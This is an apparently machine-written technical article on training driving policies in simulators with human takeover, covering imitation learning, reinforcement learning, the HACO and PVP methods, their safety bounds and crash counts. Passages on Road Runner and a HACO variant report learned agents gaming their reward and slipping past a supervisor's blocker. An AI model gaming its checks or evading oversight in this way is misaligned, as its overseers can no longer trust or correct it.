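# Training self-driving policies with human takeover in simulators, and what it shows about road safety

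## Learned driving policies, simulators and human takeover

A self-driving vehicle has to turn sensor readings into steering, throttle and braking many times a second. Engineers can write the rules for this by hand or let a program learn them from data. The learned function is called a driving policy. A half-trained policy drives badly, so researchers do much of the training in simulators, which model a road, its traffic and the physics of a car. In some experiments, a person watches the simulated drive and takes over when the policy is about to make a serious mistake. The takeover can prevent a crash and also provides a record of what the policy should have done.

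*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the simulator of that name, describes driving as a sequence of discrete time steps. At each step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image and the current speed, and returns three numbers for steering, throttle and brake. Other policies return a planned path, which a separate controller follows. A recent example is the 68-million-parameter policy in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). Its inputs are the current front-camera image, the image from one second earlier, the vehicle's speed and, optionally, points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the intended route.

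### Copying a driver

In imitation learning, a person drives while a recorder stores each observation and the action the person took, and a policy is then trained to match those actions. For *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), a driver sat at a screen and used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a simulated car in CARLA at under 60 kilometres an hour, pressing buttons on the wheel to give directions such as a left turn. The driver tried to avoid collisions but ignored traffic lights and stop signs, so a policy that copied the driver perfectly would ignore them too.

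Learning by copying recordings carries no risk during training, because the policy does not drive until training is over. Once it drives, small errors can take the car into situations the recordings do not cover. Suppose the demonstrator always kept within 20 centimetres of the lane's centre, and the policy, at 54 kilometres an hour, holds a heading that is one degree off. The car drifts sideways from the centre at about 26 centimetres a second. In less than a second it is further out than the demonstrator ever was, and in a little over three seconds a car of ordinary width touches the line of a 3.5-metre lane. By then the camera shows a view that no training image contained. The policy has no example of steering back from there, so its next action may well be worse than the last. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations in the training data differ from those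 the policy meets when it drives.

A policy can match its demonstrator almost exactly on recorded data and still leave the road, because one small error can lead to many more. Suppose the policy errs in one step out of a thousand on familiar views, and a drive lasts one minute at ten steps a second. If errors had no lasting effect, the policy would make an average of 0.6 errors per drive. If the first error instead takes the car into unfamiliar situations and the policy never recovers, it spends an average of about 150 of the 600 steps off course. Over two minutes, the average is about 500 of 1,200 steps. This is a worst case, since real policies sometimes recover.

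Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, recorded about an hour of expert driving in MetaDrive, a lighter simulator than CARLA. The expert reached the destination in 98 percent of the recorded drives, but a policy that simply copied those drives reached it in about 1 percent of test drives. An hour is very little data, so distribution shift may not fully explain the gap. Other work has used partial remedies. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 14 hours of human driving and injected noise during data collection to make the policy more robust. KE:SAI used about 1,800 hours of public recordings.

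Even with more recordings, a policy can still develop what is usually called the copycat problem. In ordinary traffic, a car's current speed predicts its next speed so well that a policy can reduce its training error by carrying on as before, and it then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. To counter this, KE:SAI withheld the speed input during the first stage of training, so that the network had to learn from the images. Most end-to-end systems, which learn the whole path from sensor data to driving decisions, still imitate logs of human driving, and Wang (2026) argues in *DriveZero* that the quality and coverage of those logs limit what the systems can learn.

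### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstrator. The policy drives, a scoring rule rates what happens, and training makes well-rated behaviour more likely. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, set out the standard vocabulary, which later sections use:

- The state *s* is the situation at one time step, for instance the positions and speeds of all vehicles and the layout of the road. The policy often sees only part of it.
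- The action *a* is what the policy does in that state.
- The reward *r* is a number that rates the step.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.
- The action value Q(*s*, *a*), or Q-value, is the total discounted reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on:

Q(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

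Here E is the average over everything that might happen next. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a 100-point penalty for a collision three seconds ahead lowers the value of the action that leads to it by about 74 points. Many algorithms estimate Q with a second network and adjust the policy toward the actions with the highest values, so a delayed penalty can still correct the steering that caused it.

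The policy learns to avoid collisions by having them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning experiment in which a training episode ended when the car reached its goal, ran out of time or hit something. A crash in a simulator only requires a restart, but crashing to learn on a street would be intolerable, and even a person supervising from the driver's seat would be at risk.

Writing the reward is also hard. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a sum of five terms that rewarded speed and progress toward the goal and penalised collision damage, overlap with the sidewalk and overlap with the opposite lane. That formula does not penalise a car for passing ten centimetres from a pedestrian. Designers can add terms for clearance and harsh braking, but Li and colleagues consider it intractable to write by hand a reward that produces overtaking, yielding, emergency stops and negotiation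 with other drivers all at once. A policy can also collect reward in ways its designers did not intend.

Reinforcement learning has nevertheless advanced quickly. The 2017 CARLA policy trained for 10 million steps, roughly 12 days of continuous driving. *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, by Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, reports a simulator that runs 10.5 million vehicle steps per second on eight graphics processors. Its policies learn by self-play on CARLA's maps, in traffic made up of other learning vehicles, without human driving data. They come close to the best results on several planning benchmarks. The reported speed is for simulating traffic behaviour, not for rendering realistic camera images. Fast simulation makes extensive trial and error practical, but it doesn't establish whether the reward describes good driving.

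### Taking the wheel

Human takeover provides a third kind of training signal. The policy drives, as in reinforcement learning, and a human supervisor demonstrates how to drive, as in imitation learning, but only where the policy needs help.

In a session like those Li and colleagues ran in MetaDrive, a person sits with their hands on a steering wheel and watches the policy drive on a simulated road. If the policy drifts toward a car parked on the right, the person presses a paddle beside the wheel, brakes and steers left. The simulator then applies the person's commands, while the policy continues to compute what it would have done. The policy's action might be a slight right turn at 40 percent throttle, and the person's a firm left turn with light braking. The program stores both actions, the state in which they arose and a marker for the takeover. After passing the parked car, the person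 returns control to the policy.

In symbols, the action that reaches the vehicle is

*â* = *I* · *a*ₕ + (1 − *I*) · *a*ₙ

where *a*ₕ is the person's action, *a*ₙ the policy's, and *I* equals 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The combination of person and policy that drives the car during training is the mixed policy. It is usually a better driver than the learned policy inside it, a point that matters for every safety figure such a session produces.

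The stored pair marks one action as right in that state and another as wrong, which an ordinary demonstration does not do. An algorithm can learn scores from such comparisons and use them in place of a reward. The pair is also relevant to distribution shift. Because the policy steered itself toward the parked car, the person's correction starts from a situation the policy actually gets into, rather than from the path an expert would have driven from the start. The stretches without a takeover are harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues take the absence of intervention to mean that the driving agrees with what the person wants, but the record would look the same if the supervisor had looked away for a moment.

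The supervisor's time limits how much training human takeover can provide. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, or ten steps a second. On average, the person drove for 8,316 of those steps, or 28 percent, and the takeover rate fell as the policy improved. No one can supervise millions of steps a second, so the case for takeover depends on how much a policy can learn from each minute of human attention.

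### CARLA and MetaDrive

CARLA simulates city driving in some visual detail. The first version had 18 combinations of light and weather and two towns, one with 2.9 kilometres of road for training and the other with 1.4 kilometres for testing. Cars and pedestrians followed simple built-in rules. A server computes the physics and draws the scene, while the researcher's program sends it driving commands and receives sensor readings. A policy in CARLA can work from camera images alone, or from information no real car would have, such as the exact location of every other road user.

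Li, Peng and colleagues (2021) built the *MetaDrive* simulator to test generalisation, because a policy that has learned to drive in one town often fails in the next. They gave up photorealistic graphics for speed and variety, and the simulator runs at up to 300 frames a second on a standard PC. It builds maps by joining standard road pieces one at a time, trying again when a new piece overlaps the existing road, so it can always produce roads the policy has not seen. It can also import maps and traffic recorded on real roads. MetaDrive can supply camera images or a bird's-eye view, but the takeover experiment described above used a compact list of numbers: the car's own motion, directions to the destination and 240 distance readings like those from a lidar (laser scanner).

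Researchers use simulators instead of real cars because simulators are cheaper, safer and easier to control. Equipping and running even one robotic car takes substantial money and staff, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out, and a single car would not meet enough rare events to learn from. Nobody can stage a child running into the road in front of a real vehicle. The uses listed in CARLA's current documentation include tests that would be dangerous or impossible on a real road. Researchers can also restart a simulator from the same point as often as an experiment requires.

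CARLA is still under active development. According to its home page, the current release, CARLA 1.0, runs on the Unreal Engine 5.8 graphics engine, includes 15 maps and simulated cameras, lidar and radar, and can turn recordings of real drives into simulated scenes. TIER IV (2026), the company behind the open-source driving software Autoware, announced in November that it had helped add Autoware support to CARLA 1.0. Much published research used the older 0.9 series, which runs on Unreal Engine 4. The latest 0.9 release on CARLA's *Downloads* page is 0.9.16, announced in *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025). Because the graphics and maps differ between the two series, CARLA results are hard to interpret without a version number.

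### Three questions about safety

People who call a takeover method safe may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own evidence.

Whether training was safe depends on the collisions and other failures that occurred while the supervisor was on duty. These figures describe the mixed policy, so they can be excellent even if the learned policy is very poor, provided the supervisor is alert and quick.

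A test of whether a trained policy is safe alone in the simulator must run without a human who can intervene. It should also be closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions determine its next inputs. Li and colleagues tested this way on 50 scenes kept out of training. One variant of their method, trained without a penalty for triggering takeovers, shows why unaided testing is necessary. The policy learned to head for the edge of the road, where the person would take over, and it completed no test drives alone. The result also depends on how the test defines success. Dosovitskiy and colleagues let their policies ignore speed limits and traffic lights, and counted a drive as successful if the car reached its goal in time.

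To put a policy on real roads, a developer needs a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe for a stated use. Real driving involves other people, and its sensors and physics differ from the simulator's. Simulator results can be part of the evidence only as far as the simulated traffic resembles real traffic. In CARLA's first version, the other cars were programmed to obey speed limits and traffic lights, so a good score there is little evidence of how a policy copes with a driver who ignores both.

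## How takeover limits crashes during training

While a supervisor is on duty, the vehicle's crash rate depends on how often the policy proposes a dangerous action, how often the supervisor lets one through, and how well the supervisor drives after taking over. Researchers have tried to derive a safety guarantee from these factors, and several groups have counted crashes in practice.

### The mixed policy

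Li and colleagues, who named their method HACO (Human-AI Copilot Optimization), let the takeover indicator *I* depend on the state and the proposed action, so that *I*(*s*, *a*) is 1 wherever the supervisor would reject *a*. The probability that the mixed policy takes action *a* is then

π_b(*a* | *s*) = π_n(*a* | *s*) · (1 − *I*(*s*, *a*)) + π_h(*a* | *s*) · *G*(*s*)

Here π_n is the learned policy, π_h is the person's own way of driving, and *G*(*s*) is the probability that the learned policy proposes something the person rejects:

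*G*(*s*) = ∫ *I*(*s*, *a*′) π_n(*a*′ | *s*) d*a*′

The vehicle therefore carries out either an action that the policy proposes and the person accepts, or one that the person chooses after rejecting the policy's proposal. Suppose that, near a parked car, the policy proposes going straight with probability 0.6 and steering toward the car with probability 0.4. The person always rejects the second action, so *G* is 0.4. After taking over, the person steers away with probability 0.9 and goes straight with probability 0.1. The mixed policy then goes straight with probability 0.64, steers away with probability 0.36 and never steers toward the car.

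Real sessions don't fit the formula exactly. The formula requires the person to judge each action before it takes effect, but someone at a steering wheel reacts to what the car has already begun to do. The indicator also depends only on the current state and action, while a real takeover lasts for seconds and includes steps at which the policy's proposed action would have been harmless.

### A person blocks, then a program

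Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) came closer to the formula in *Trial without Error* because they could slow the environment down. They trained reinforcement learning policies on three Atari games while a person watched every frame and blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe. They chose which events counted as catastrophes: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A blocked action never reached the game, and the policy received a penalty for proposing it.

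The person stopped after about four and a half hours. The researchers trained an image classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and tuned it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker then supervised the policy for another 12 to 24 hours while the game ran at full speed.

The policies caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game without oversight. Oversight eliminated catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders, and reduced deaths in Road Runner from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

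Road Runner was harder partly because a policy could score more by dying at the right moment, which let it repeat the first level instead of playing the lower-scoring second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the policy began to wait in the top right corner of the screen until its pursuer, the Coyote, caught it. The Blocker did not stop this, probably because the corner looked unlike its training images, and the death rate climbed almost to the unsupervised level. Trial and error is an effective way to find such gaps in supervision when they lead to reward. Saunders and colleagues checked the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

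The supervisor also could not safely leave once the policy had learned. In a comparison run, a policy that received large penalties but was not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes. The protected Pong policy still attempted about one catastrophe per hundred episodes after it had mastered the game. These attempts stopped only when the researchers froze its learning and removed the randomness from its choices. They concluded that continued training made the network forget what it had learned from earlier penalties.

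The method is limited mainly by the human time it requires. Saunders and colleagues estimate this as the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker, which replaces the person. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. A safer policy requires more human time because it attempts catastrophes less often. If it attempted one every 100,000 observations, collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days.

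In these games, a last-moment change of action could avert every catastrophe, but that is true of only some driving accidents. If a car enters a bend much too fast, a supervisor who takes over halfway round may have no safe action left.

A program can also supervise from the start. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) used a trained driving program in MetaDrive that overrode the learning policy whenever the program's own probability of choosing the proposed action was too low. Training crashes fell almost to zero, below the supervising program's own level. That program completed 86 percent of its test drives, and training crashes rose when the researchers substituted weaker programs that completed 60 or 30 percent.

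### HACO's bound

That result suggests that training can be only about as safe as the supervisor allows. Li and colleagues tried to prove it with a bound, a ceiling on the failures to expect if the supervisor's error rates stay below given values. Let *C*(*s*, *a*) equal 1 if an action leads to an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The quantity they bound is the discounted sum of failures under the mixed policy:

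*V* = E[*C*₀ + γ*C*₁ + γ²*C*₂ + …]

They call it a cumulative probability, but it is an expected count and can exceed 1. Three numbers describe the supervisor:

- ε is the action error rate, the highest probability, in any state, that the person's own action is unsafe.
- κ is the missed-intervention rate, which is meant to capture how often the person fails to stop an unsafe action.
- *K*′ is the tolerance, the size of the largest set of actions that the person would let through in any state.

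The printed result is

*V* ≤ [ε + κ + γε²*K*′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The proof starts from the person driving alone, who accumulates at most ε/(1 − γ) discounted failures. It then adds the extra risk of letting the policy drive. During a takeover the extra risk averages zero, because the person drives just as they would have done anyway. When the person does not intervene, the policy's action may be unsafe in itself, for which the proof allows κ. It may also lead to a state from which the person would fail later, for which the proof allows γε*K*′/(1 − γ). Added together, these steps give

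*V* ≤ [ε + κ + γε*K*′/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

with ε where the printed theorem has ε². The square is almost certainly a slip, since the 2021 proof for the program supervisor follows the same route and ends with ε to the first power.

The error makes a large difference. Suppose steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, so that the whole set of actions has an area of 4, and the supervisor never accepts more than half of it, so that *K*′ is 2. With γ = 0.99, the value HACO used in training, and ε = κ = 0.001, the printed formula gives 0.22 and the corrected one gives 20. The corrected bound is too loose to be reassuring, since a car that failed at every step would score 100 and the person driving alone scores at most 0.1.

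A more fundamental error is that the proof twice drops π_n(*a* | *s*) from an integral, which is valid only if π_n never exceeds 1. Steering is continuous, so π_n is a probability density, which can be far greater than 1. For example, a policy that always steers within a band 0.01 wide has an average density of 100 inside that band. In the formula, κ is also the area of the unsafe actions that the supervisor would let through, not a probability. If that area is 0.001 and the policy puts all its actions inside it, the next step is certain to fail, but the proof allows for a failure probability of only 0.001. The 2021 proof contains the same mistake.

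### PVP's bound

Peng and colleagues reach a simpler result for their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP). Their policy is deterministic (it proposes exactly one action in each state), so the problem with densities does not arise. They also count any action that violates the person's intentions as a failure, whether or not it causes a crash.

At each step, either the person is driving or the policy is. The person drives in a share ψ of the steps, the takeover rate, and makes an undesired move with probability at most ε. The policy's undesired moves get past the person in at most a share κ of all steps. Each step therefore adds at most κ + εψ, and discounting turns this into

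*S* ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

where *S* is the expected discounted number of violations.

With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and ψ = 0.3, the bound is 0.0013/0.01, or 0.13 violations. If κ rises to 0.01, the bound rises to 1.03. If ε rises to 0.01 instead, the bound rises only to 0.4, because the person's driving errors count only while the person is driving. With these values, a tenfold rise in missed takeovers therefore raises the bound more than a tenfold rise in driving errors after a takeover.

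The figure of 0.13 seems small partly because later violations are discounted. With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100 steps, or about ten seconds of driving at ten steps a second. A violation one minute into the drive counts about 0.002 times as much as one at the start. Without discounting, 0.0013 violations per step would add up to 39 over a session of 30,000 steps, or 309 with κ at 0.01.

κ depends on the policy as well as on the supervisor's attention. If a supervisor misses one undesired action in a hundred and the policy proposes such an action in a tenth of all steps, κ is 0.001. If a less trained policy proposes one in half of all steps, κ is 0.005, even though the supervisor is just as attentive. This makes early training the riskiest period, even without accounting for fatigue or slow reactions.

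The proof also has a gap. Peng and colleagues assume that ε and κ hold on average over the states the person visits when driving alone, but then apply them to the states the mixed policy visits, which overlooks distribution shift. A careful driver may never be half a metre from a barrier at speed, but a supervisor may have to take over there because the learning policy has steered the car into that position. The supervisor's error rate in ordinary driving is a poor guide to their error rate in such states.

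Closing the gap would require measuring both rates in the training session itself, κ over all its steps and ε over its takeovers. The formula would then be correct, but it would add little to a direct count of the violations. HACO's stricter requirement, that ε hold in every state, does not help much either, because ε is 1 in any state where no action can prevent a crash, such as when the car is already sliding into a barrier it cannot avoid.

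Later work treats these assumptions differently. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which extends the approach to reduce disruption to surrounding traffic, keeps them and tries to satisfy them in practice by using a single supervisor with seven years' driving experience and allowing that person at most one failure. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) drops the assumption of a perfect supervisor. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) bounds how far the mixed policy's total reward can differ from its teacher's, but explicitly does not claim that safety constraints are formally satisfied.

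Even if either bound were flawless, it would apply only to the mixed policy. With a supervisor who never errs, ε and κ are 0 and PVP's bound is zero, even for a policy like the HACO variant that learned to head for the edge of the road. Drawing conclusions about the policy alone requires a theorem that connects it to the mixed policy. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (2023) provides one for a teacher policy and a student policy. It bounds the difference between the states visited with and without the teacher in terms of the takeover rate and how differently the two policies act. It also bounds how far the student's performance can fall below the best possible, in terms of the teacher's shortfall and the difference between teacher and student. Training data can therefore describe the student's solo driving well if takeovers are rare or the student already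 drives much like its teacher.

### Crashes counted in MetaDrive

The experiments provide firmer evidence than the proofs. In MetaDrive, hitting another vehicle, a traffic cone or a warning triangle counts as one crash, however hard the impact. The table lists crash totals and the number of training steps. SAC, DSAC and TD3 are reinforcement learning algorithms that train without a supervisor, and "reward-shaped" means that each crash lowers the reward. *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the last group and combines PVP with DSAC in a method called H-DSAC.

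| Experiment | Who drives in training | Crashes | Steps | Crashes per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HACO, with takeover | 30 | 30,000 | 1.0 |
| | Reward-shaped SAC | 2,768 | 1,000,000 | 2.8 |
| Peng and colleagues | PVP, with takeover | 77 | 40,000 | 1.9 |
| | TD3 | 1,740 | 1,000,000 | 1.7 |
| | Person alone | 39 | 30,000 | 1.3 |
| *From Learning to Mastery* | H-DSAC, with takeover | 32 | 50,000 | 0.6 |
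| | PVP, with takeover | 34 | 50,000 | 0.7 |
| | SAC | 7,940 | 1,000,000 | 7.9 |
| | DSAC | 7,440 | 1,000,000 | 7.4 |
| | Person alone | 23 | 50,000 | 0.5 |

HACO had about 92 times fewer crashes than SAC, which Li and colleagues describe as an improvement of two orders of magnitude, but SAC also trained for 33 times as many steps. At its average rate, SAC would have crashed about 83 times in 30,000 steps, compared with HACO's 30. SAC's crash rate per step was therefore less than three times HACO's, and the rest of the reduction came from HACO's shorter training.

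In the PVP experiment, shorter training accounts for the entire reduction in crashes. TD3 had 23 times as many crashes as PVP over 25 times as many steps, so PVP's crash rate was slightly higher. At its average rate, TD3 would have had about 70 crashes in PVP's 40,000 steps, seven fewer than PVP had.

Shorter training is still a benefit if the resulting policy is as good. HACO succeeded about as often as SAC in unaided tests and had far fewer crashes during training. But the reduction in crashes comes mainly from how much the policy learns from each correction, and only partly from the supervisor preventing collisions.

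These average rates probably understate how much takeover reduces crashes, because a run of a million steps includes a long period in which the policy already drives fairly well. Suppose SAC crashed ten times per 1,000 steps for the first 100,000 steps and twice per 1,000 afterwards. Its total would be 2,800, close to the real figure, but its first 30,000 steps would contain 300 crashes rather than the 83 implied by its average rate. Takeover would then have cut the early crash rate by a factor of ten. The averages could also overstate the reduction, since a beginner that barely moves hits very little. A fair comparison would use the same early steps of both runs.

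The H-DSAC results suggest that takeover has a larger effect. H-DSAC had about 250 times fewer crashes than SAC in 20 times fewer steps, so its crash rate was about 12 times lower. SAC crashed nearly three times as often per step as in the HACO experiment, and PVP about a third as often as in its original experiment. The set-ups differed, with 20 training scenes instead of 50, so crash rates from separate experiments are not directly comparable. In an earlier small trial on a single map, Peng, Li and colleagues also found a lower crash rate with a human supervisor, with about 6 crashes in 15,000 steps, or 0.4 per 1,000. SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts its crash penalty automatically during training, had about 450 in 185,000 steps, or 2.4 per 1,000.

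In repeated tests, HACO's crash rate depended on the set-up. It was again 1.0 per 1,000 steps in *HAIM-DRL* and rose to 1.2 in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*. When Peng and colleagues ran it with a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, it had 130 crashes in 40,000 steps, or 3.3 per 1,000, a higher rate than unsupervised SAC had in the original experiment. Even within the original experiment, three runs varied by about 11 crashes around the mean of 30.

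The crash rates of people driving alone help check the theory. These drivers crashed 1.3 and 0.5 times per 1,000 steps, which are failure rates of 0.0013 and 0.0005 per step, so the ε of 0.001 in the worked example is realistic for this simulator. In both experiments that include a person driving alone, the mixed policy crashed somewhat more often than the person, as expected if some dangerous actions get past the supervisor.

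All these rates are terrible by the standards of a real road. HACO's 30 crashes happened in about 50 minutes, or one every 100 seconds, in scenes the researchers had deliberately filled with obstacles. A supervisor who knows the crashes are simulated may accept risks that nobody would take in a real car.

Takeover also limits crashes only while a human is supervising. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) trains a policy first with human guidance and then by further reinforcement learning. The policy crashed about 36 times on average in the first stage and about 140 times in the second.

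## How a policy learns from the supervisor's corrections

After a training session with takeovers, learning rules differ mainly in how much of the recorded data they use. The earliest rules copy the person's actions and ignore the rest of the data, while HACO and PVP also learn from the actions the person rejected.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy for distribution shift called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In the first round an expert drives, and a policy learns to copy the recording. In the next round the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in every state it reaches. These new examples join the old ones, the next policy trains on the whole collection, and the cycle repeats. The loss, the quantity that training tries to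 make small, can be the same as in ordinary imitation, for example the squared difference

*L* = E[(π(*s*) − *a*ₕ)²]

but most of the states *s* now come from the policy's own driving.

One test used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that strays falls. A person supplied the steering, and a linear controller learned from images shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels, with about 1,000 examples per lap. Under plain imitation, extra laps of expert driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds, and never after 15. The kart drove at a fixed speed on one track, so the result is weak evidence about performance on unfamiliar roads. In Super Mario Bros., a policy that copied a planning program often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always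 jumped well before reaching them. DAgger collected examples of how to get free, and later policies learned from them.

The theory explains why the source of the states matters. If a policy errs at rate ε on the expert's states, plain imitation can add a cost of up to *T*²ε over a drive of *T* steps. For a policy that errs at rate ε on the states it visits itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε

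Here *J* is the expected total cost of a drive in which each step costs between 0 and 1, and π\* is the expert. The number *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. For a one-minute drive of 600 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, the first bound allows an extra cost of 360. If the expert can always correct an error within 20 steps, *u* is at most 20 and the second bound allows 12. If an error causes a crash that nobody can undo, *u* can be as large as the number of steps left, and the second bound is then no better than the first. DAgger approaches the second bound after enough rounds, provided that a single policy can fit all the collected labels and that the loss is strongly convex, which it generally isn't for deep networks.

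DAgger's practical weakness is that the expert has to label every step without controlling the car, which at ten steps a second means 600 labels for each minute of driving. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, so their labels get worse when it doesn't respond to them. DAgger can also let the expert drive for a random share of the steps, but control then switches back and forth, which feels to the expert like a delay in the steering and may make them overcorrect. Either way, a half-trained policy drives the car some or all of the time.

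### HG-DAgger

In Human-Gated DAgger, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until they hand it back. Only the person's actions during takeovers are added to the training data, and the loss function stays the same.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road with a stationary car roughly every 30 metres. The policy received seven numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane. Its training data began with 10,000 recorded human actions, and each of five rounds added up to 2,000 more. In simulation, collisions and road departures fell faster and more steadily than with DAgger, whose results became erratic in later rounds as the person's share of control shrank.

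Kelly and colleagues then tested the policies in a real car among simulated obstacles. The policy trained by plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger's had one collision and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. The published rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each. If HG-DAgger's drove as far, zero collisions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues treat the result only as a reason for further testing.

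The researchers also used the takeovers to decide when to count the policy as uncertain. The policy consisted of several networks, and the researchers recorded how much the networks' outputs disagreed each time the person took over. They set the threshold for uncertainty at the average disagreement over the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as in situations below it.

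HG-DAgger discards everything the policy did while the person watched without taking over. After retraining, the policy may behave differently in situations it used to handle and make new mistakes that no takeover has covered. In unaided tests in MetaDrive, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of only 0.04, and Peng and colleagues measured 0.05. Li and colleagues attribute the poor result to not giving extra weight to the takeover data, which was scarce compared with the 30,000 steps of ordinary human driving used to train the initial policy.

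### Intervention Weighted Regression

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, keep both kinds of data and give the takeovers more weight. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), minimises

*L* = E_takeover[(π(*s*) − *a*ₕ)²] + E_policy[(π(*s*) − *a*ₙ)²]

The first average covers the steps in which the person drove, and the second covers the steps in which an earlier policy drove without interruption. Each training batch contains equal numbers of both, so if the person drove a tenth of the time, each takeover step counts nine times as much as each step the earlier policy drove. The second average keeps the new policy close to the earlier one, so that it still reaches the situations in which the person has shown what to do.

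The original IWR experiments used a simulated robot arm. When the task was to insert a rod into a ring, IWR succeeded in 87 percent of attempts, compared with 75 percent for both HG-DAgger and a version that kept all the data but did not balance it. IWR also reached 87 percent when it learned from the data collected with HG-DAgger, which suggests that the improvement came from the learning rule rather than from better corrections. In MetaDrive, Li and colleagues found that IWR succeeded in 64 percent of unaided drives, while Peng and colleagues found 47 percent. Each result came from a single training run.

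The second term treats every action the person allowed as correct. In the second before a takeover, the policy may already be steering toward the parked car, and IWR trains it to steer that way again. The rule also doesn't use the rejected action, so the policy learns what the person did but not what they were trying to prevent.

### Adding takeovers to a reward

An imitation rule cannot judge the person's actions. With a reward function, the algorithm can compare the person's action with the policy's and set how closely to follow the person's. *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents such a method, Hug-DRL. It builds on TD3, which trains a value network to estimate Q alongside the policy network.

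The simplest way to add takeovers is to let the value network learn from the person's action and the reward that follows it. However, the policy network improves by small changes to its current action. It can settle on a mediocre action and never reach the person's, even if the value network comes to rate that one higher. Wu and colleagues therefore add an imitation term for the takeover steps:

*L* = −Q(*s*, π(*s*)) + ω · (*a*ₕ − π(*s*))²

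with the weight

ω = λᵏ · (max[exp(Q(*s*, *a*ₕ) − Q(*s*, π(*s*))), 1] − 1)

where *k* counts the training episodes and λ is slightly less than 1. If the value network rates the person's action 0.5 higher than the policy's, the part in brackets is 0.65. If it rates the person's action lower, the weight is zero and the policy doesn't imitate it. The factor λᵏ gradually reduces the person's influence. The obvious difficulty is that the value network has to judge the person from the start, when its own estimates are at their worst and the policy most needs help.

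In five driving scenarios that the policies had not seen in training, Hug-DRL completed every test drive, while TD3 without a human completed 85 percent. Two other variants with human help did worse than TD3 alone. The one without an imitation term completed 77 percent, and the one with a fixed weight completed 65 percent. Wu and colleagues suspect that some poor human actions disrupted the learning. The percentages fit a total of 26 test drives, so Hug-DRL's lead over TD3 alone is four drives.

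A related method, described in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), uses the same comparison to decide which stored takeovers to replay most often. The priority of a takeover step is the size of the value network's current prediction error plus exp[Q(*s*, *a*ₕ) − Q(*s*, π(*s*))]. A human action rated 1 higher than the policy's adds 2.7 to the priority, and one rated 1 lower adds 0.37. The paper reports a more than sevenfold gain in learning efficiency on the driving task. Both methods still depend on someone writing a good reward.

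### HACO

HACO does without a reward. Its policy learns to choose actions with a high proxy value, to keep its choices varied and to avoid takeovers:

maximise E[Q(*s*, *a*) − α log π_n(*a* | *s*) − Q_int(*s*, *a*)]

The proxy value Q comes from the takeovers. For each takeover step, training reduces the difference

Q(*s*, *a*ₙ) − Q(*s*, *a*ₕ)

which lowers the value of the rejected action and raises that of the person's. This idea comes from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for learning from fixed datasets. By itself it would give useful values only near takeovers. HACO therefore adds temporal-difference (TD) learning, which moves the value of each action toward the value of what follows it. The loss is

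[Q(*s*, *â*) − γ(Q(*s*′, *a*′) − α log π_n(*a*′ | *s*′))]²

where *â* is the action that reached the vehicle, *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is an action the policy would choose there. An ordinary TD loss would include the reward for the step. Here all the information about good and bad driving has to come from the person.

The term −α log π_n measures entropy, or how widely the policy spreads its choices, and α sets its weight. Without variety in its actions, the policy would rarely reach the states with high proxy values, and TD learning would have little to pass back to earlier steps. The person is ready to take over, which keeps this exploration within limits.

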